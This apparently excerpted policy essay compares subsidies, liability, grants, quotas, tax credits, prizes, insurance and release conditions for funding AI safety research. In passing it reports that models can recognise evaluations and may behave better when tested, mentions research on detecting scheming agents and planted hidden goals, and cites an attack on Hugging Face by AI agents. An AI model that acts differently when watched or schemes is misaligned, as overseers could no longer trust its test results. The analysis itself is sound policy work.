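The subsidy and the doubled liability each let the company exactly break even, so slightly more of either would make the project worthwhile. The subsidy costs taxpayers $5 million. Doubling liability costs them nothing, but the company pays twice as much for any harm the system fails to prevent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a formal model of businesses that build products on another company's AI, finds a similar trade-off. In the model, audits and fines raise safety investment without public money but cut profits and might slow adoption, while subsidies raise both investment and profits at public expense.

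The release condition is a much stronger incentive. The company will do the project as long as the release is worth more than the project's $5 million cost, and a frontier model can earn billions. For the same reason, a mistake by the regulator could be expensive. If officials demanded a $10 million project that prevented only $1 million of harm, the company would still comply.

In the last row, the company claims the subsidy on $10 million of spending, but $4 million of that is ordinary product work it would have done anyway. It spends the other $6 million on monitoring and receives a $5 million subsidy. If the harm falls in proportion to real spending, the project prevents $30 million of harm. The company gains $2 million, whereas an honest company would break even. Each further $1 million it relabels adds $500,000 to its profit, so if nobody checks, its most profitable choice is to relabel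 everything and build nothing. If a monitoring system is useless until it is finished, relabelling even 40% of the spending could mean that the subsidy prevents no harm.

Relabelling wouldn't help the company under liability, because damages depend on the harm and not on what the company calls its spending.

### Telling safety research from other research

An auditor could probably catch a company that reported its office rent as safety research. Work that makes a model both safer and more capable is much harder to classify, and many common measures of safety don't separate safety from capability.

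In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. They measured the general ability of 26 chat models using the single combination of scores from 12 knowledge and reasoning tests that best accounted for the differences between models. This capability score explained about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

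Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capabilities. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these "alignment" benchmarks behave much like capability benchmarks. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

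Their result applies to benchmarks and doesn't show that alignment research is worthless. A method can make a particular model safer without making it more capable, even if safety and capability usually rise together. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of something irrelevant would have one too. But they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, so a legislator can't safely choose one just because it sounds like a measure of safety.

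Later work has found other problems. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, and people would do so 92% of the time. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than with customers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A government that paid for higher safety scores might therefore reward larger models, models that recognise tests, or chance differences in scores.

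### Grants and industry funds

Grants can pay for research that no company would profit from, and the recipients usually have no model to sell. The British government's AI Security Institute launched one of the largest grant programmes, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the project combined grants, computing power from Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and venture capital for companies that sell alignment products.

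UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received over 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards. Total funding had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. The money has drawn in people from outside the field, including economists working on how to design rules for AI systems and physicists trying to make training more predictable.

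The demand shows that more researchers want to do this work than the fund can support, but it doesn't show that their projects will succeed. Public funding can also be unreliable. The institute had promised to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year and pointed applicants to other grants.

Medicine offers better evidence that public research reaches industry. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues found in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) that each extra $10 million in US National Institutes of Health grants led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. But drug companies could sell what they built on that research. If a university used a $10 million grant to develop the monitoring system in the example, the system would reduce harm only if the company installed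 it, and the researchers might need access to the company's models to make it work.

A sudden increase in grants could also raise salaries more than output. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that much of the increase in US government research spending went to higher pay, so earlier studies might have overstated the spending's effects by 30% to 50%. The problem could be worse in AI safety, which has only about 1,100 full-time workers, although higher pay would eventually attract more people.

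#### Money from the companies

An industry fund lets competitors share the cost of safety research that benefits them all. If a $10 million monitoring system would save five developers $5 million each, they could split the cost and each gain $3 million. But a company that contributes nothing can still use the published results.

The existing fund is small. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports just over $10 million since October 2023, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It is also slow. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals that the fund had requested about a year earlier. Those projects had received more than $5 million in total. The projects include ways to detect scheming by AI agents and tests of whether agents could carry out large-scale attacks,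 both of which several developers could use.

### Spending quotas

A spending quota makes companies fund safety research themselves. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A quota of one third would be an enormous increase. For Anthropic, a third of the computing it used for training, research and internal work would have cost almost $2 billion in the first half of 2026, or over $3 million for each of the world's roughly 600 technical safety researchers. Computing-heavy experiments and automated research could use some of it, but a company that had to meet the quota immediately would probably make up the rest by relabeling other work as safety research.

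AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a quota on computing power instead of money. The government would require companies to use one share of their computing power to serve customers and another for safety research, ideally done in the open. They could use the rest to develop more capable models.

Unless a company must also reserve a minimum share of its computing power for customers, it could meet a safety quota without slowing its capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories and finds that a 25% safety share leads them to put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research, up from 50%. The added safety work still lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit.

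In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether additional computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking more from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service. Gan presents these as results of assumed risks, not as forecasts.

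Early safety research is more valuable in Gan's model because it protects against every later danger. Whether the computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends largely on how the company already divides its computing power. If more than about 64% goes to capability research, slowing that research is the smaller sacrifice. According to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers, so by Gan's reasoning it should take more from research.

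He also finds that the government could set a constant safety share in advance with little loss, unless safety work also makes models more capable. This exception could be important, because some of the most useful safety research does make models more capable. A regulator can measure total computing power fairly easily, but would have to examine individual experiments to know what they were for.

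### Tax credits

A tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on research, and the company chooses the projects. Economists have studied credits for ordinary research in detail. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), by Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, compared companies just below and just above a new size limit in a 2008 British reform, which made some medium-sized companies eligible for generous relief. The eligible companies patented much more for up to seven years, and so did other companies working on similar technology.

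Frontier developers would probably respond less. The same study attributes the large effects partly to smaller companies' difficulty in raising money, and a company that investors value at over $1 trillion has little such difficulty. A credit would still make safety research cheaper relative to other work, but only if it excluded that work, and the British scheme shows that such limits are hard to enforce. The tax authority estimated that about a sixth of the scheme's cost in 2020–21 went on mistaken or fraudulent claims.

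China cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24.2% of the research spending these companies reported was really other expenses relabelled as research. Chinese officials only had to distinguish research from administration. Distinguishing safety research from capability research would be harder, so the invented 40% in the example is not obviously too high.

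In the simulations, a threshold also worked better than an ordinary credit when relabelling was common. A credit rewards every relabelled dollar, but a company that has reached a threshold gains nothing by relabelling more. This is a reason to prefer a quota to a tax credit for AI safety.

Congress could instead attach conditions to tax breaks that AI companies already receive. A booklet from Senator Warner's office (2026) proposes denying faster tax write-offs to AI data centers that don't earn one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings. The proposal concerns energy and water. It can work because an independent body already rates buildings, but no equivalent rating exists for the safety of AI models.

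### Prizes, purchases and exclusive rights

With a prize, the government pays only for a result, so it doesn't need to judge anyone's spending. Bengio and colleagues suggest both prizes and advance market commitments, in which buyers promise to purchase a product if it meets a standard.

The US defence research agency DARPA used prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws automatically. In the final round, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA could choose winners fairly because it knew where the planted flaws were. Organisers of a similar contest could ask teams to find hidden goals planted in models, as Marks and colleagues did.

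Purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. In 2007, donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death in children, and poor countries began using them in 2010. Companies had already mostly developed these vaccines, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to start new research. The vaccine case is therefore better evidence that purchase commitments would help spread a proven AI monitoring system than that they would lead someone to invent one.

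Drug companies also respond to the promise of a temporary monopoly. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies seven years of market exclusivity and a tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) found a lasting increase in clinical trials for the more common of these diseases, but a smaller effect for the rarest. A later study by Yin found that companies also sought the benefits by developing drugs for subgroups of common diseases, which they labeled as rare diseases.

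Exclusive rights are a poor reward for AI safety research, since the public wants every developer to use a good method. A legislature could offer another reward, such as faster review of a company's next model. The US government has tried this with drugs for neglected diseases, whose makers receive a voucher for quicker review of another product. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the research on these vouchers in 2020 and found little or no effect on drug development.

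### Liability, near misses and insurance

There is some evidence that the threat of lawsuits leads to safer technology. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs did more research on their products, except at very high costs, where they did less. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, apparently because buyers had less reason to pay for devices that reduced the risk of a lawsuit. If AI customers are liable for harm, they too may pay more for a safer model.

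These studies cover harms that regularly lead to lawsuits. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't pay and shareholders lose only what they invested. An opinion column in Common Dreams argues that Congress should therefore also consider making executives and directors personally responsible when they certify a dangerous model without due care. That could make them more careful, but even their entire wealth would cover only a tiny fraction of the damage.

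#### Weil's penalty for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil addressed the bankruptcy problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed that when AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for that risk while the company still exists and has money.

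Suppose careless deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor break-in that costs $20 million. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after a break-in, the company expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The company then has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the catastrophic risk.

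Weil's proposal is meant for events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ordinary damages would cover the victims' losses. Under his proposal, a court would also consider how likely it was that the same failure would cause far greater harm.

The weak point is the estimated chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Experts might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred, and the penalty would vary just as much. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the award in the example is 50 times the ordinary damages. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. If victims or regulators discovered only half of them, the penalty would have to double to have the same effect.

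#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure against harms too large for them to pay for. If the company in the example were liable for all of the harm but could pay only a tenth before going bankrupt, its insurer would be responsible for the rest. The insurer could then lower the premium if the company installed the monitoring system. Since the system prevents $50 million in expected claims, the discount could easily exceed the system's $10 million cost.

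That depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the system works. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the insured company will lose even the $5 million incentive it started with. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do less to reduce risk than scholars expect, partly because a company can take one insurer's safety advice and then buy a policy from another.

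Insurers also seem reluctant to cover the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. A $1 trillion catastrophe would use up roughly all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private insurance and, after a major accident, to contribute to a common pool. It also capped their total liability at around $16 billion. The pool gives operators a reason to watch each other, but any harm above the cap is uninsured.

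### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for certified developers exempts a company from some lawsuits if it has met a set standard. Suppose the company in the example expects to pay $20 million in damages over its model, but will owe nothing if it installs the $10 million monitoring system. That gives it a good reason to install the system. But suppose another precaution, which isn't part of the standard, costs $2 million and would cut the damages by $5 million. The company would have taken that precaution if there were no safe harbour, but now has no reason to because it won't owe the damages anyway.

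A safe harbour works well only if the standard includes nearly every worthwhile precaution and officials keep it up to date. That seems unlikely while researchers are still discovering how models fail.

AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so outside researchers who look for weaknesses can lose their accounts or face lawsuits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do this work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

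Legal protection for researchers has a partial precedent in computer security. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, though companies can still sue them. Such protection costs the government almost nothing and can help researchers expose monitoring systems that don't work, but it doesn't pay anyone to build better ones. Some attackers will also claim to be researchers when they are caught.

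### Conditions on release and training

Two bills before Congress would attach conditions to a model's release, but neither would require the model to be safe. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed for the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part before releasing a model, or pay steep daily fines. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the federal government access to frontier models for security testing, but companies could ignore the resulting advice, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

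A condition creates a direct demand for safety research only if the company can fail to meet that condition. Under either bill, the company in the example could hand over its model, be warned that it needs better monitoring, and still not spend the $10 million. Officials would learn more about the model, which could help with a later law or lawsuit.

Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter rule, in which a developer must make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risks stay within limits the government has set. The burden of proof gives the company a reason to fund research on how to prove safety as well as how to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues also propose that stricter rules take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so companies could start the research early.

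IFP, an American think tank, applies a similar idea to automated AI research. The government would identify which activities are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safer automation, protecting society, or serving more customers. This is more flexible than forbidding the work, but it needs a reliable threshold and an incentive large enough to outweigh the rewards of winning the race.

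#### What happened with cars

Car emissions rules show that a demanding standard can produce new technology. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut two major pollutants by 90% within about five years, although nobody had a proven way to do it. The companies won several delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The full standards took effect some years later. Regulators could enforce the standards because they could measure tailpipe emissions.

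Companies could cheat even on that measurement. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions in ordinary traffic. An AI regulator would similarly need evidence from models in use, especially if models can detect tests without being programmed to.

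A release condition would also conflict with the companies' spending plans. According to the Common Dreams column, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, and this creates a powerful incentive against any pause. But the same commitment could help safety research once a regulator has blocked a model. Anthropic would still be paying for the computers, and it calls its computing power a "single, fungible pool", as Gan notes, so it could use the idle part for the safety research it needs to get the model released.

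### What the companies ask for

Neither OpenAI's June blueprint nor Anthropic's June framework includes a safety spending quota, a tax credit for safety research, or a prize. In October 2025, OpenAI did urge the White House to extend a tax credit for computer chip factories to AI data centers and servers, but that would lower the cost of building AI without requiring any more safety work.

| Instrument | OpenAI | Anthropic |
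|---|---|---|
| Public research money | Asks for CAISI grants to assessors and academic centers (June blueprint) | Asks for money for evaluators and for biological and cyber defence (June framework) |
| Liability | Wants accountability for severe harms; names no standard (June blueprint) | Wants ordinary state liability to survive (June framework) |
| Immunity for compliant developers | Sought possible protection in March 2025; opposes "blanket" safe harbours (June blueprint) | Opposes it (June framework) |
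| Legal protection for sharing safety information | Asks for it (June blueprint) | Asks for it (June framework) |
| Power to block an unsafe release | Opposes it for CAISI (June blueprint) | Offers several versions (June framework); narrower in its October draft |

The two companies request public money mainly for testing models and defending against attacks, with much less for alignment. Anthropic concedes that its plans for making society resilient to loss of control are less developed and need far more work. Both companies contribute to the Alignment Project, so they evidently see some value in public alignment research, but neither has made a larger version of the project a central request to Congress.

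Anthropic and OpenAI agree most clearly on legal protection for sharing information. Anthropic wants developers to be able to exchange defensive research and details of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" to share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. This would let one company's research protect users of other companies' models. But Khan reads OpenAI's request as an antitrust safe harbour and warns that competitors could use information-sharing meetings to agree on when to release products. Existing protections for cybersecurity cover narrow technical facts about attacks. She wants any permission to share to be narrow, and she wants antitrust agencies to weigh the effect on competition directly.

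Anthropic's position on liability is potentially the most costly to itself, since it leaves victims free to sue even a developer that has followed every federal rule. But neither company has asked Congress to make developers liable for more harm than they are now, the change that would alter the decision in the example.

### Which instruments fail worst without good measurement?

If nobody could reliably tell safety research from other work, or a safe model from a dangerous one, all the instruments would work less well and some would do damage. The table ranks them by how badly they would fail, worst first. The order is a judgement based on the mechanisms and evidence above, and the differences between neighbouring ranks are small.

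| Rank | Instrument | What happens when measurement fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immunity for certified developers | Victims lose the right to sue in exchange for a certificate that means little |
| 2 | Tax credits | The public pays for relabelled work, possibly without limit, and may speed up the race |
| 3 | Release and training conditions | Dangerous models gain official approval, or safe ones wait |
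| 4 | Compulsory insurance | Premiums ignore precautions, though victims still receive money |
| 5 | Spending quotas | Companies relabel work and the public feels safer than it is |
| 6 | Penalties for near misses | Courts set arbitrary amounts and companies hide incidents |
| 7 | Prizes and purchase commitments | The sponsor pays for a result that doesn't matter, up to a fixed sum |
| 8 | Grants and industry funds | Some projects achieve nothing, up to a fixed budget |
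| 9 | Ordinary liability | Companies still pay for harm that occurs, but have little reason to prevent a catastrophe |
| 10 | Protection for outside researchers | Some people abuse it, at little public cost |

Immunity ranks first because it removes liability, an incentive that works without anyone measuring safety, and replaces it with an incentive that depends on such measurement. Release conditions could rank lower if developers had to prove their models were safe, because a company that couldn't do so would have to keep its model off the market. That would be expensive but wouldn't endanger the public.

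A policy whose failure would do little harm may also achieve little when it works. Protecting outside researchers, for example, would not get the $10 million monitoring system built, while a release condition almost certainly would. Some risks are also easier to measure than others. Testers can already measure hacking ability fairly well, so a release condition limited to cyber risk would be much safer to adopt now than one that covered loss of control.
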